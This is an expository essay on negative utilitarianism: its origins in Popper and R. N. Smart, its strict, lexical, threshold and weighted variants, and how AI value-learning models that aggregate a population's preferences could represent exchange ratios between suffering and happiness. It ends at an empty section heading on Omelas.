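# Negative utilitarianism, and how models of a population's values weigh the reduction of suffering

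## What negative utilitarianism claims, and what a model of a population's values is

Negative utilitarianism is a family of moral views on which reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness. In the strict form, only suffering counts. In milder forms, happiness has some weight, but less than an equal amount of suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart coined the name in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) for a position he wanted to refute. He had found it in two endnotes to Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945).

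AI researchers have begun to build models that infer what people value from their choices and then combine the results across a population. Engineering decisions are therefore starting to partly determine how much influence negative utilitarianism has, though whether the view is right remains a question for ethics. A moral view can be weak in a population because few people profess it or because it matters little to those who do, and distinguishing the two requires careful definitions.

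### Welfare, and the classical way of adding it up

A utilitarian judges an act by its effect on welfare, meaning how well or badly life goes for everyone the act affects. Philosophers typically use "well-being" and "utility" to mean the same thing as welfare, while happiness is a narrower idea, according to the online textbook *Introduction to Utilitarianism*. The textbook lists four commitments that define utilitarian theories. Consequentialism holds that one ought to promote good outcomes. Welfarism holds that only the welfare of individuals makes an outcome good or bad. Impartiality holds that a given amount of welfare counts the same whoever has it, and aggregationism holds that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it.

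Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick were classical utilitarians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classical utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if the total good for all minus the total bad for all is greater than for any other act open to the agent. Only pleasure is good in itself, and only pain is bad in itself. The two totals have equal weight, so ten units of pleasure exactly make up for ten units of pain. Classical utilitarians also accept what *Types of Utilitarianism*, another chapter of the textbook, lists as the total view of population ethics. On that view, adding a happy person to the world makes the world better.

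Negative utilitarians keep the four commitments but change how suffering is subtracted from happiness. Suppose a woman has one free evening and two neighbours. One has a bad toothache, and she could spare him hours of pain by driving to the all-night pharmacy. The other is in good spirits and would enjoy company and a film. Say that the drive removes 10 units of suffering and the film adds 12 units of happiness. A classical utilitarian would tell her to watch the film. A negative utilitarian might disagree because of the exchange ratio, which is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. For a classical utilitarian the ratio is 1. At a ratio of 3, the film would have to add more than 30 units of happiness to outweigh the drive, so she should drive. On the strict view, no amount of happiness from the film could outweigh relieving the toothache, even if more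 happy neighbours came to watch.

The example is artificial, both because nobody can measure pleasure and pain in units and because the two camps would usually agree. A toothache is usually worse than a film is good, and pain also spoils happiness. Smart himself remarked that maximising happiness requires much of what minimising suffering requires. The two camps disagree when the pleasure really is larger than the pain, or when many people get the pleasure and one person bears the pain.

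### Popper's endnotes and Smart's name for them

Popper wrote very little about this. In a note to his fifth chapter, he lists the principles of humanitarian ethics that seem to him most important: tolerance towards all who are not themselves intolerant, the recognition that all moral urgency comes from the urgency of suffering, and the fight against tyranny. Under the second, he proposes replacing the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering". He calls the new formula one of the fundamental principles of public policy, though "admittedly not the only one".

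Popper argues in a note to the ninth chapter that a person in pain makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. He also rejects the utilitarian scale behind the toothache example, which treats degrees of pain as negative degrees of pleasure. He holds that pleasure cannot morally outweigh pain, least of all when one person feels the pain and another the pleasure. He concedes that rational argument cannot completely settle the point.

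He was thinking about governments. William Gorton, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, connects the remarks with Popper's case for piecemeal reform, in which a government changes one institution at a time and watches what happens. Poverty, unemployment, war and disease are targets that such a government can identify, and people agree on them more easily than on what would make everyone happy. A plan for perfect happiness is more dangerous, because its planners can excuse almost any present misery as the price of a better future. Popper held that the misery of one generation must not serve as a mere means to the lasting happiness of later ones. (Gorton also credits Popper with the name "negative utilitarianism". That is a slip, since the name is Smart's.)

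In his two-page journal reply, Smart treats the formula as a principle for judging any act and asks what it would imply for a ruler who could kill all of humanity painlessly. Simon Knutsson traces this objection to the philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who made it in Swedish in 1955. Smart grants that the formula has some advantages as a conservative political principle, because people agree on evils more readily than on goods. He also knows that Popper set two other principles beside it, tolerance and resistance to tyranny, but he denies that they are basic in the same way, since one can justify them by something further. Tyranny, for example, leads to misery in the long run. He also argues that anyone who took the suffering principle seriously would let it override the other two.

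That last step goes well beyond what Popper wrote. R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart (1989), argued in an essay also called *Negative utilitarianism* that a charitable reader should not take Popper for a negative utilitarian in his brother's sense. Popper's wording supports him. Popper proposed the formula for public policy, as one principle among several, and he also wanted people to share unavoidable suffering, such as that from a food shortage, as equally as possible. No utilitarian sum includes that demand, since the total suffering is the same whether one person bears all of it or a hundred people bear a hundredth each. So the theory that philosophers have argued about since 1958 is largely R. N. Smart's construction, based on Popper's rule of thumb for policy.

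### Suffering-focused views that are not utilitarian

Popper fits better into the wider class of suffering-focused ethics, which includes every moral view that gives special priority to reducing suffering. Negative utilitarians are the members of this class who also accept the utilitarian principles that only outcomes count, that everyone's suffering counts equally, and that all suffering is added into one total.

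Many people hold only part of this view. Someone may believe she has an unusually strong duty to relieve suffering and also a duty never to torture. She would refuse to torture one person even to save two others from torture, while a negative utilitarian who expected no further consequences would do it. Others give extra weight to the suffering of the worst off, so its distribution matters to them as well as its amount. Some writers focus on developing the character to notice suffering and respond to it, and they may have no formula for weighing anything.

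Any attempt to count negative utilitarians has to distinguish them from people who are suffering-focused in a broader sense. A nurse who tells an interviewer that relieving pain comes first is suffering-focused, but she has not said that enough mild headaches could outweigh one person's agony, or that she would break a promise whenever doing so slightly reduced the world's total suffering. Counting people like her as negative utilitarians would overstate how common the view is.

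Philosophers also use the narrower name, "negative utilitarianism", in different ways. Knutsson uses it only for the theory that tells us to minimise suffering and nothing else, while others include milder versions. Someone who gives suffering twice the weight of happiness is a negative utilitarian only in the wider sense. That sense is more useful for studying whole populations, because a person's exchange ratio can be anywhere from 1 upwards, and the strict view is the far end of that range.

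### What it means to model the values of a population

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people value from their choices, ratings or statements, so that a machine can act on it. Engineers could instead specify the values by hand, but they tend to make mistakes, and most people would struggle to put numbers on their own values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) gives definitions precise enough to work with.

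They start from a list of values and separate two things that everyday talk runs together. A *grounding* fixes what each value means in a given setting, by ranking the options according to how well they serve that value. A person's *value system* is then a set of positive weights, one for each value, that sum to 1. For an option e, the model computes

score(e) = w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e),

where A₁(e) is how well the option serves the first value on the list and w₁ is the weight that the person gives to that value. She never has to supply a weight herself. She compares options two at a time, saying which of them serves a given value better and which she prefers overall, and the learning procedure searches for groundings and weights that reproduce her answers.

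Modelling the values of a society rather than one person also requires deciding whether to combine its members' values into a single system. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing scheme in which researchers identify the values relevant to a society, estimate each member's value system, and aggregate these into a single system. In both papers, the researchers replace the last step. They sort people into groups with similar preferences and keep a separate set of weights for each group, arguing that a single system can misrepresent a diverse society. Both approaches produce a population-level value model.

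The number of groups can range from one, which gives the shortest description but may fit few people well, to one per person, which fits everybody but summarises nothing. The researchers measure both sides of this trade-off. *Representativeness* is the average share of a person's stated preferences that her group's weights reproduce. *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it falls to zero when two groups are the same. Because representativeness is an average over people, a model that is wrong about one person in a hundred on every comparison, and right about everyone else, still scores 0.99.

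The tests so far have had little to do with moral philosophy. The 2025 study used real data on choices between train routes, and the 2026 study used artificial decision problems. Both also assume that people in a society nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. That may be reasonable for the speed of a train, but it is less safe for welfare. Two people can agree about every pain and pleasure in an outcome and still disagree about whether the outcome is better, because one of them counts each unit of pain three times.

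### Exchange ratio, prevalence and personal intensity

People call a moral view "strong" or "weak" without saying what they are measuring. The exchange ratio is part of the content of the view: how much happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. Prevalence is the share of a population that holds the view. Personal intensity is how much the view counts for someone who holds it, against her family, her work, her promises and whatever else she cares about. (Severity is something else again. It is how bad an experience of suffering is for the one who has it.)

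A person can have a very high exchange ratio and a very low personal intensity. Anna, for example, is convinced that no amount of happiness makes up for any suffering. In her value system this conviction has a weight of 0.05, while family has 0.6 and work 0.35. On Saturday she can take a shift at a hospice or go to her sister's birthday party. On a scale from 0 to 10, the shift scores 10 for reducing suffering and 1 for family, the party scores 0 and 8, and both score 0 for work. The shift comes to 0.05 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1 and the party to 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so Anna goes to the party.

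Her colleague Ben has a mild exchange ratio of 2, but he gives the welfare of others a weight of 0.7, family 0.2 and work 0.1. He faces the same choice with his own sister. Ben counts happiness too, so the party scores 2 on his welfare scale instead of 0. Overall, the shift scores 7.2 and the party 3.0, so Ben spends Saturday at the hospice, and anyone who watched only that Saturday would guess that he was the strict negative utilitarian.

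Anna's ratio determines her choice when nothing else is at stake. If she has to divide a public fund between painkillers and a street festival, and the decision doesn't affect her family or her work, she gives all of it to painkillers, however good the festival would be. The weight of 0.05 multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cannot change which option she prefers.

People can sincerely believe that one outcome is better than another and still let that belief decide very little of what they do, so Anna can hold the view even though she also places a weight of 0.6 on her sister. A philosopher might object that she does not hold it at all, because utilitarianism is a theory of what one ought to do, all things considered, and leaves no room for a rival weight. That is a fair point about the theory, but it is too strict as a description of people.

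The builder of a model has to decide where to put the exchange ratio. If "less suffering" and "more happiness" are separate values on the list, on a common scale, the ratio is the first weight divided by the second. Weights of 0.3 and 0.1 give a ratio of 3, and their sum, 0.4, is the personal intensity of the whole concern for welfare. In the 2026 paper every weight is greater than zero, so this ratio is always finite and the model can only approximate Anna's view. If the list has a single value called "welfare", its weight measures only personal intensity, and the grounding sets the exchange ratio. The whole society shares one grounding, so the model then has to give Anna and Ben the same exchange ratio, possibly one that neither of them holds.

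Averaging also loses information about how many people hold a view. Suppose 2 percent of a population hold the strict view, each with a personal intensity of 0.05, and everyone else gives it no weight. The average weight is 0.001. It would also be 0.001 if one person in a thousand held the view and cared about nothing else, so the average alone is not enough to tell the two populations apart.

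## How the versions weigh suffering against happiness

Let H be all the happiness in an outcome and S all the suffering, both positive numbers on one scale. A classical utilitarian scores the outcome as H − S. Negative utilitarians use various other rules, which can differ so much that the same outcome is best under one and worst under another.

### Four rules and three evenings

Suppose a town has money for one evening event. A concert would give the audience 30 units of happiness and leave ten people with a mild headache, at 1 unit of suffering each. A fireworks display would give 60 units of happiness, but a stray rocket would burn one spectator, who would suffer 10 units. A fairground would give 100 units of happiness and leave twenty people with a mild headache. A classical utilitarian subtracts suffering from happiness, which gives scores of 20, 50 and 80, and so would choose the fairground.

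On the strict view, the score is −S. The concert and the fireworks tie, with 10 units of suffering each, and the fairground comes last. The extra happiness at the fireworks does not break the tie.

On a lexical view, happiness (H) counts only when the options have equal suffering (S). Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The fireworks now come first, the concert second and the fairground last. Two real policies almost never produce exactly the same amount of suffering, so the strict and lexical views would rarely lead to different decisions.

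The weighted view scores an outcome as H − kS, where k is the exchange ratio and is greater than 1. At k = 3, the concert scores 0, the fireworks 30 and the fairground 40, which is still the classical order. At k = 5, the scores are −20, 10 and 0, so the fireworks rank first. The fairground has 40 more units of happiness than the fireworks and 10 more units of suffering, so it falls behind them once k exceeds 4. It has 70 more units of happiness than the concert and 10 more units of suffering, so it falls behind the concert once k exceeds 7. Above 7, the weighted ranking is the same as the lexical one. For any fixed list of outcomes, a high enough k reproduces the lexical ranking, but no single k works for every list, because another list could include an outcome with enough extra happiness to outweigh its extra suffering at that k.

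A lexical threshold view also considers severity. Someone with this view sets a threshold for a single experience, say 5 units, and first compares T, the suffering in experiences beyond that threshold. If T is equal, they use an ordinary sum, H − S or H − kS. Only the burn is beyond the threshold, so the fireworks rank last. With k = 1, the ordinary sum ranks the fairground above the concert.

| View | Rule | Ranking, best first |
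|---|---|---|
| Classical | Maximise H − S | Fairground, fireworks, concert |
| Strict | Minimise S | Concert and fireworks tied, fairground |
| Weighted, k = 5 | Maximise H − 5S | Fireworks, fairground, concert |
| Lexical | Minimise S, then maximise H | Fireworks, concert, fairground |
| Lexical threshold | Minimise T, then maximise H − S | Fairground, concert, fireworks |

The fireworks rank first on the lexical view and last on the threshold view because S doesn't measure severity. Ten headaches add up to one burn, so a lexical negative utilitarian treats them as equally bad. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) defines the threshold view so that suffering beyond the threshold is worse than any amount of milder suffering, and no amount of happiness can outweigh it. The difference matters in objections that compare torture with pinpricks, where a strict negative utilitarian has to choose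 the torture if the alternative is enough pinpricks. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson*, many lexical versions avoid this conclusion because they treat torture as worse than any number of pinpricks.

### Letting the sufferer draw the line

The threshold of 5 units was arbitrary. Some philosophers derive a threshold from more general principles, but this doesn't settle where it lies. In a consent-based version, suffering is beyond the threshold if the person enduring it would not, at that moment, agree to continue it in exchange for anything she could have later. Someone with a mild headache would accept another hour of it in return for a week's holiday, while the burned spectator might refuse any offer.

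Whether someone accepts suffering in exchange for a reward can depend heavily on when they are asked. A dental patient may agree to a procedure beforehand and be glad of it afterwards, yet refuse any reward while the drill is on the nerve. On the consent-based view, her refusal during the procedure is decisive.

Critics reply that the point at which people stop consenting depends on willpower as well as pain, so two people with equally bad pain could fall on different sides of the line. The line is also still sharp, since enough happiness can make up for pain just short of the breaking point, but no amount can make up for pain that is barely worse. This jump causes further problems when outcomes are uncertain. The consent-based version does, though, replace a number that a philosopher picks with a fact about the sufferer, at least in principle.

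In *Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism*, Tomasik starts from three intuitions about the badness of suffering that cannot all be true. Rejecting one leads to the strict view, rejecting another to the threshold view, and rejecting the third to a weighted view that he calls "negative-leaning". He does not know which view he accepts, but he thinks all three have roughly the same practical conclusions. That is plausible if k is very high, and Tomasik uses "negative-leaning" only for views that give suffering vastly more weight. It is much less plausible if k is 2, because someone with that weighting would choose the fairground, as a classical utilitarian would.

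### Sixteen kinds of negative utilitarianism

H and S are totals, which can be calculated in several ways. One can add up moments or whole lives, and count only the future or all of history. One can also let a person's pleasures offset her own pains before comparing her with anyone else. In *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995) distinguish sixteen kinds of negative utilitarianism. Eight are strong, giving all the weight to suffering, and eight are weak, giving happiness some weight but less than suffering.

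| Group | Kinds | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, pure | 2 | Total suffering; or total suffering, with its equal distribution as a tie-breaker (their reading of Popper) |
| Strong, mixed | 4 | Suffering left over after happiness has cancelled some of it, within each life or across all lives, in the future or in all of history |
| Strong, level | 2 | Total suffering beyond a certain level; or the number of people beyond that level |
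| Weak, lexical | 5 | The worst moments; total suffering and then total happiness; the worst-off person's lifetime; the worst-off person's future; the total for bad lives and then the total for good ones |
| Weak, weighted | 3 | Sums with one fixed weight for suffering, by moment or by life; or sums with weights that vary |

None of the sixteen is quite the lexical threshold view. The level kinds come closest, but they give no weight to milder suffering. Someone who held one of these views would be indifferent between the concert and the fairground, even if the number of headaches doubled, because neither causes severe pain.

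In the mixed kinds, the amount of net suffering depends on how suffering and happiness are added up. Arrhenius and Bykvist describe two people. The first has had 9 units of suffering and will have 5 of happiness, and the second has had 7 of happiness and will have 6 of suffering. If we count whole lives and total each one separately, net suffering is 4, because the first person ends at −4 and the second ends above zero. If the second person's surplus can cancel part of the first person's deficit, net suffering is 3. If we count only the future, net suffering is 6 when each life is totaled separately and 1 when the two are combined.

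Arrhenius and Bykvist reject all four mixed kinds. Suppose a woman has had 20 units of happiness and faces either 18 units of suffering or 1. Her life contains more happiness than suffering either way, so on the lifetime versions it makes no difference which future she gets. The versions that count only the future have the same problem whenever both futures contain more happiness than suffering. Arrhenius and Bykvist also reject all strong views, because on these views there is no reason to make a happy person happier, even when doing so would make nobody worse off.

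Weak views do give such a reason, but the lexical kinds also have odd results. On the kind that compares the worst moments, a life with one moment at 8 units of suffering and every other moment at 7 is better than a short life with one moment at 9 and two at 1. This holds however long the first life lasts. The kind that puts the worst-off person first favours four lives at 21 units of happiness each over one life at 20.9 and three at 60.

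In the weighted versions, the same k can make a life count as good or bad, depending on whether it multiplies the suffering in each moment or only the net suffering of a whole life. Suppose k is 3 and a man's life contains 10 units of happiness and 6 of suffering. Weighing each moment separately gives 10 − 18 = −8, so his life makes the world worse. Weighing his life as a whole gives 10 − 6 = +4. Because that total is positive, the extra weight on suffering doesn't apply, and his life makes the world better.

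### Putting a ceiling on happiness

Arrhenius and Bykvist, writing for a Swedish project on the ethics of energy use, use a uranium mine as one test case. Radiation from the mine gives cancer to a few people who live nearby, while a very large number of consumers, who would have good lives anyway, benefit slightly from the electricity. Arrhenius and Bykvist think it absurd that enough small gains could justify ruining the lives of the people who get cancer.

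A fixed k cannot prevent this. If one resident suffers 500 units and k is 1,000, the consumers need more than 500,000 units of happiness to outweigh her suffering, and a million consumers gaining 1 unit each have twice that. The strict view has the same problem when the small gains are relief from suffering. If a scientist could cure the common cold only by subjecting one person to horrendous experiments, enough colds would together involve more suffering than that person's, so minimising S would require the experiments.

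Their own theory uses weights that vary. They call it WUN, for weak unequal-weighted negativism, and it has three steps:

1. A moment of suffering counts in proportion to how bad it is, without limit. The value of a happy moment rises with how pleasant it is, but more and more slowly, and it never reaches a ceiling g.
2. To value a life, add up all its negative moments. Then put its happy moments in order from best to worst, with values p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and add p₁ + αp₂ + α²p₃ + …, where α is between 0 and 1. However many happy moments there are, this part stays below g/(1 − α).
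3. To value a population, add up all the lives with negative value, and treat the positive lives as step 2 treats happy moments, with a second factor β.

If g is 10 and both factors are 0.9, no life can be worth more than 100, and all the good lives together can't be worth more than 1,000. Once the bad lives in a world add up to −1,000, no further happiness can make that world good. Arrhenius and Bykvist call this "radical suffering". The exchange ratio in their theory therefore rises without limit as happiness is added to a world.

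WUN solves the problem of the mine because the consumers' gains are happiness, but it does not help when the gains are relief for people whose lives are also bad. For example, a doctor in a refugee camp can either treat one patient, which leaves everyone in the camp with a period of pain worth −6, or treat everyone else, which improves their periods to −5 but leaves the patient at −100. If all of them have lives with negative value, WUN implies that the doctor should abandon the patient when there are more than 94 others. Arrhenius and Bykvist admit that WUN is inadequate here. It addresses the trade between suffering and happiness, but not the trade between severe and mild suffering, on which the threshold view differs from the others.

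### Counting frustrated preferences or cravings

So far H and S have meant pleasant and unpleasant experience. Arrhenius and Bykvist adopt that reading because it is simple, but they also mention welfare as the satisfaction of preferences and welfare as the possession of things such as friendship, health and knowledge. Some philosophers have reached conclusions close to the strict view by changing what they add up rather than how they weigh it.

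In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), the German philosopher Christoph Fehige defends a view he calls antifrustrationism. It holds that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all, and only a frustrated preference makes the world worse. Suppose a company advertises a toy until every child in town wants one, and then gives every child the toy. Ordinary preference utilitarians would count thousands of new satisfactions. On Fehige's view, nothing has improved, because the children didn't need the toy before the advertisements. He thinks we ought to satisfy the preferences people have, but have no duty to create people with satisfied preferences.

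Antifrustrationism is a theory of what makes a world good or bad. It becomes a theory of what people should do, negative preference utilitarianism, when combined with a duty to minimise frustration. This theory can differ from hedonistic negative utilitarianism in ordinary cases. For example, if a man's friends mock him behind his back, his preference not to be mocked is frustrated even if he never finds out and never suffers.

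Lukas Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017) applies a similar idea to experience, drawing on Buddhist thought and Epicurus. According to Gloor, an experience is as good as it can be for someone if she has no craving, meaning a consciously felt need to change something about it. The stronger the craving, the worse the experience. A craving can arise because something bothers her, such as a tight shoe, or because she is picturing something she would like, such as a cigarette. Gloor's scale runs from flawless down to terrible, with no positive half, so deep contentment, intense pleasure and dreamless sleep are all equally good.

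A person has preferences even when she is unconscious, but she has a craving only while she feels it. Gloor gives the example of wishing he were at the beach instead of at work. If a colleague starts an enjoyable conversation and he forgets about the beach, his craving is gone, although he never got there. Fehige would presumably still count a frustrated preference if Gloor went on wanting to be at the beach without thinking about it.

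Gloor also does not count all pain as bad. People with pain asymbolia report that they feel pain but are not bothered by it, and Gloor thinks this pain is not bad for them. He tests the theory on someone lying comfortably in bed at three in the morning. She could walk through the cold for a minute and then have two hours of the greatest pleasure of her life, which she would afterward forget. A hedonist must think she misses something by staying in bed. Gloor thinks staying is perfectly fine, unless she starts to crave the pleasure or has made pleasure one of her goals.

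Gloor does not offer tranquilism as a complete moral theory. He allows that other things, including a person's goals, may also matter morally. If only experiences mattered, H would always be zero under tranquilism, and minimising S, maximising H − kS and the lexical rule would all give the same ranking. A tranquilist therefore needs no exchange ratio between happiness and suffering, but has to defend the claim that pleasure has no value beyond displacing cravings. Many people who remember a very happy day will find that claim hard to accept.

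### Whether a weighted view is a separate view at all

People who count happiness need to measure it in the same unit as suffering. Arrhenius and Bykvist compare this to weighing objects, some of which have negative weight and make the pile lighter. Their approach needs a ratio scale, which has a true zero and on which one pain can be twice as great as another. They concede that it is a big "if" whether welfare can be measured this way.

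The usual contrast between a k of 1 and a higher k, where k is the weight given to suffering relative to happiness, requires a scale that measures both. Their sizes on that scale must be matters of fact that don't depend on anyone's values, and when several people are involved, the scale must apply to all of them. Knutsson asks what becomes of the weighted view if no such scale exists.

Suppose two observers agree that a party produced 20 units of happiness and that a guest broke his wrist. The first estimates the pain at 10 units and multiplies it by a k of 3. The second estimates it at 30 units and uses a k of 1. Both get a total of 20 − 30 = −10. If the second's estimates of suffering are always three times the first's, they will agree about every choice, even though the first calls himself a negative utilitarian and the second calls himself a classical one. We can therefore infer only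 the product of k and the estimated pain from their choices.

If there were an independent fact about how large a pain is, at least one of two people who disagree about its size would be wrong. Knutsson finds it plausible that there is no such fact, because judgements of size already contain judgements of value. He imagines someone who says that the misery of a depressed person about to commit suicide is as large as the joy of a researcher who has just made the discovery she worked for all her life. A person with a more negative view might answer that only a heroin rush, or happiness beyond anything a human has felt, could match the misery. The two could agree completely on what the depressed person and the researcher are going through, and both accept H − S (happiness minus suffering) as their formula, but still disagree about whether the joy is as large as the misery.

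Philosophers noticed the difficulty before Knutsson. James Griffin raised it in 1979 and concluded that he knew of no plausible form of the negative doctrine. Thomas Hurka wrote in 2010 that without a neutral way to compare pleasures and pains, the difference between symmetric and asymmetric views disappears. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), argued that the weighted view appears incoherent because there is no obvious natural unit for a scale that covers both happiness and suffering.

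Knutsson's main reply is that the classical view depends on the unit just as much. To say that a unit of happiness counts the same as a unit of suffering, one has to know what a unit of each is. This seems right, so a classical utilitarian cannot use the missing unit as an argument for her own view. However, the reply does not explain what k means.

Others believe that the unit exists. Knutsson cites Jamie Mayerfeld and Torbjörn Tännsjö, who both hold that happiness and suffering are objectively measurable. Mayerfeld thinks suffering is worse than happiness is good, while Tännsjö gives both equal weight. Tännsjö takes the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit, an idea that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881. On that definition k has a clear meaning, and Mayerfeld and Tännsjö really do disagree about its value. A sceptic could still ask why one noticeable step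 of pain and one of pleasure should count as the same amount. Survey researchers have faced the same problem and have tried to equalise the unit for their respondents.

Knutsson points out that even when suffering and happiness are measured in a common unit, suffering can be given extra weight in two ways. Suffering may be worse for the person herself than an equal amount of happiness is good for her. Or the two may be equally important in her own life, while her suffering matters more to the value of the world. Someone who holds only the second view could accept suffering in exchange for an equal amount of happiness in her own life, but refuse to impose the same trade on the world.

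For people who do not believe in a unit for comparing suffering with happiness, Knutsson suggests treating "weak negative" as a comparative label. It then describes someone who tends to judge suffering as more severe, and happiness as smaller, than other people do when they look at the same facts. People with strict or lexical views do not need this comparative definition, because they compare suffering only with suffering and happiness only with happiness. People with a threshold view need the unit only when severe suffering is equal.

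The ratio can also be a range instead of a single number. Arrhenius and Bykvist propose this for comparisons between people. If there are several acceptable ways of putting two people's welfare on one scale, one outcome counts as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on all of them. The same method works for pleasure and pain. If the acceptable ways of matching them put the ratio anywhere between 5 and 9, the fireworks are better than the fairground on every one of them, because the ranking of those two reverses at 4. The ranking of the concert and the fairground reverses at 7, within that range, so neither is better than the other.

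## Arguments for giving suffering more weight

Even if everyone agreed on a unit for pleasure and pain, anyone who set the exchange ratio above 1 would still need a reason. Philosophers' reasons support very different ratios. Some would justify a ratio only a little above 1, while others, if sound, mean that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering.

### An appeal for help

Like Popper, the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld thinks that suffering calls for help more urgently than a lack of happiness does. He defends this asymmetry in a 1996 article and his book *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999). Magnus Vinding quotes one of Mayerfeld's test cases in *Suffering and happiness* (2020). Surgeons give patients an anaesthetic to spare them the agony of an operation. Suppose a drug without drawbacks could give people a joy as intense as that agony. Mayerfeld finds it quite clear that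 supplying this drug would matter less than supplying the anaesthetic.

The argument's first premise is that if equal amounts of happiness and suffering counted equally, the joy drug would be as important as the anaesthetic. Its second premise is that the joy drug is less important. If both are true, equal amounts of happiness and suffering do not count equally. This doesn't settle the exchange ratio, since someone who counts suffering twice as much as an equal amount of happiness would also put the anaesthetic first.

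Some explanations of the case lead to much higher ratios. Vinding cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that suffering contains an "urgency of change", and the writer Michael St. Jules, who argues that things matter only if they matter to someone. Suffering matters to whoever has it, but an absence of pleasure need not matter to the person who lacks it. If so, the joy drug has no importance for people who are content without it. This is close to Fehige's and Gloor's views and goes well beyond what Mayerfeld says about the drug. Mayerfeld treats relieving suffering as a duty that other duties can override, but he may be stricter about the very worst suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* cites him for the view that such suffering matters more than anything else.

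In *Compassionate Principlism*, Adam Braus (2024) finds the same asymmetry in medicine. Many bioethicists work with four principles: justice, autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. Braus wants to replace "doing good" with a principle of compassion, which forbids trading some people's suffering for other people's happiness. He points out that a cosmetic surgeon defending her work morally is more likely to talk about patients whose depression or distress over their bodies she relieved than about how much other patients enjoy their new appearance.

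One reply is that nobody can really imagine the joy drug. The worst human pains may be much more intense than the best human pleasures. An evolutionary explanation is that an injury can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while one more meal improves them only slightly. Someone trying to imagine a joy as intense as the pain of surgery without anaesthetic may just imagine a very good day. *Is my suffering focus a bias?*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, describes this as a frequent objection and adds that the imbalance between pains and pleasures need not hold for artificial minds.

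The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* responds that even if the best pleasures were as intense as the worst pains, they would not necessarily have equal moral weight. People who believe in equal weights need an argument too. That is fair, but the objection still weakens the evidence from Mayerfeld's case. Someone who puts the anaesthetic first may be giving extra weight to suffering, or may just think the agony is larger than the joy. As with the guest who broke his wrist at the party, the choice shows only the product of weight and estimated size, not each one separately.

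Another reply is that a patient on the operating table is much worse off than anyone who would be offered the joy drug. Many philosophers who are not suffering-focused think that a benefit of any kind matters more when it goes to someone worse off. To test separately for an asymmetry between pain and pleasure, we can put both in the same life. Suppose a woman could go without the anaesthetic and, in return, have a joy the next day as intense as the pain. If she would refuse the trade, pain seems to count for more even when the same person gets both. If she would accept it, the asymmetry may apply only when one person gets the pain and another gets the pleasure. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Christopher Woodard likewise distinguishes between two questions, whether bad things affect a person's own good more than equal good things do and whether they have more moral weight.

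Griffin (1979), in *Is unhappiness morally more important than happiness?*, prefers to explain the asymmetry between suffering and happiness as one that arises between people. He holds that it takes a good deal more benefit to justify inflicting suffering on somebody else than to justify accepting the same suffering oneself. He thinks considerations of justice deal with such cases better than a general rule that suffering has more weight.

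### Whether another person's pleasure can make up for pain

Derek Parfit (1984) argues that benefits to someone else cannot compensate a person for a burden, which he calls the Claim about Compensation. For example, a man who has a painful knee operation is compensated if he can go hiking afterward, but not if a stranger goes hiking instead. Parfit considers the claim clearly true, except that benefits to people we love can compensate us.

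Many writers draw a stronger conclusion, which Parfit calls the Objection to Balancing. It holds that mere benefits to other people can never morally outweigh one person's burden. The word "mere" leaves room for reasons of justice, so a government may tax the rich to help the poor, but it may not burden anyone only because others would gain more than that person loses. John Rawls and Robert Nozick both objected to utilitarianism along these lines. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes Nozick's version, that using a person for another's benefit ignores the fact that "his is the only life he has".

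The Claim about Compensation leads to the Objection to Balancing only if we also assume that when nothing compensates a person for a burden, nothing can morally outweigh it. A utilitarian can deny this, because a benefit to someone else can morally outweigh a burden without compensating the person who bore it. Providing the benefit only has to be more important than relieving the burden. Parfit says that a benefit is greater than a burden if everyone would choose to have both rather than neither, with the burden coming first. For a utilitarian, such a benefit also morally outweighs the burden, whoever receives it.

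Parfit thinks philosophers often miss the difference between the two claims. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry wrote that the happiness of a million people utterly fails to compensate for the torture of one. Parfit agrees, but denies that this shows the torture matters more morally. Braus misstates Parfit's claim as "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", which is Popper's wording and a view Parfit does not defend.

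Parfit's own theory of personal identity gives the utilitarian some further support. He believes that a person's identity over time consists only in physical and psychological continuity, with no deeper fact behind it. If so, the unity of a life is less deep than most people assume, and so are the boundaries between lives, which he compares to borders between countries rather than to the lines between black and white squares on a chessboard. But the theory can also support the other side. Suppose parents impose a hardship on a small child so that he will benefit as an adult. If the child and the adult are only weakly connected psychologically, the later benefit may not fully compensate the child, even though it comes within his own life.

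The Objection to Balancing would not support negative utilitarianism even if it were true. The objection is that no benefit to other people, including relief from pain, can outweigh one person's burden. Relieving a thousand people's headaches therefore couldn't outweigh one patient's agony, yet a strict negative utilitarian adds up the headaches and lets them outweigh it. Like a classical utilitarian, she gives no weight to the boundaries between people. Parfit mentions a weaker form, on which the benefits to others must be much greater than the burden. This amounts to an exchange ratio above 1, but only for trades between people.

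### The child in Omelas

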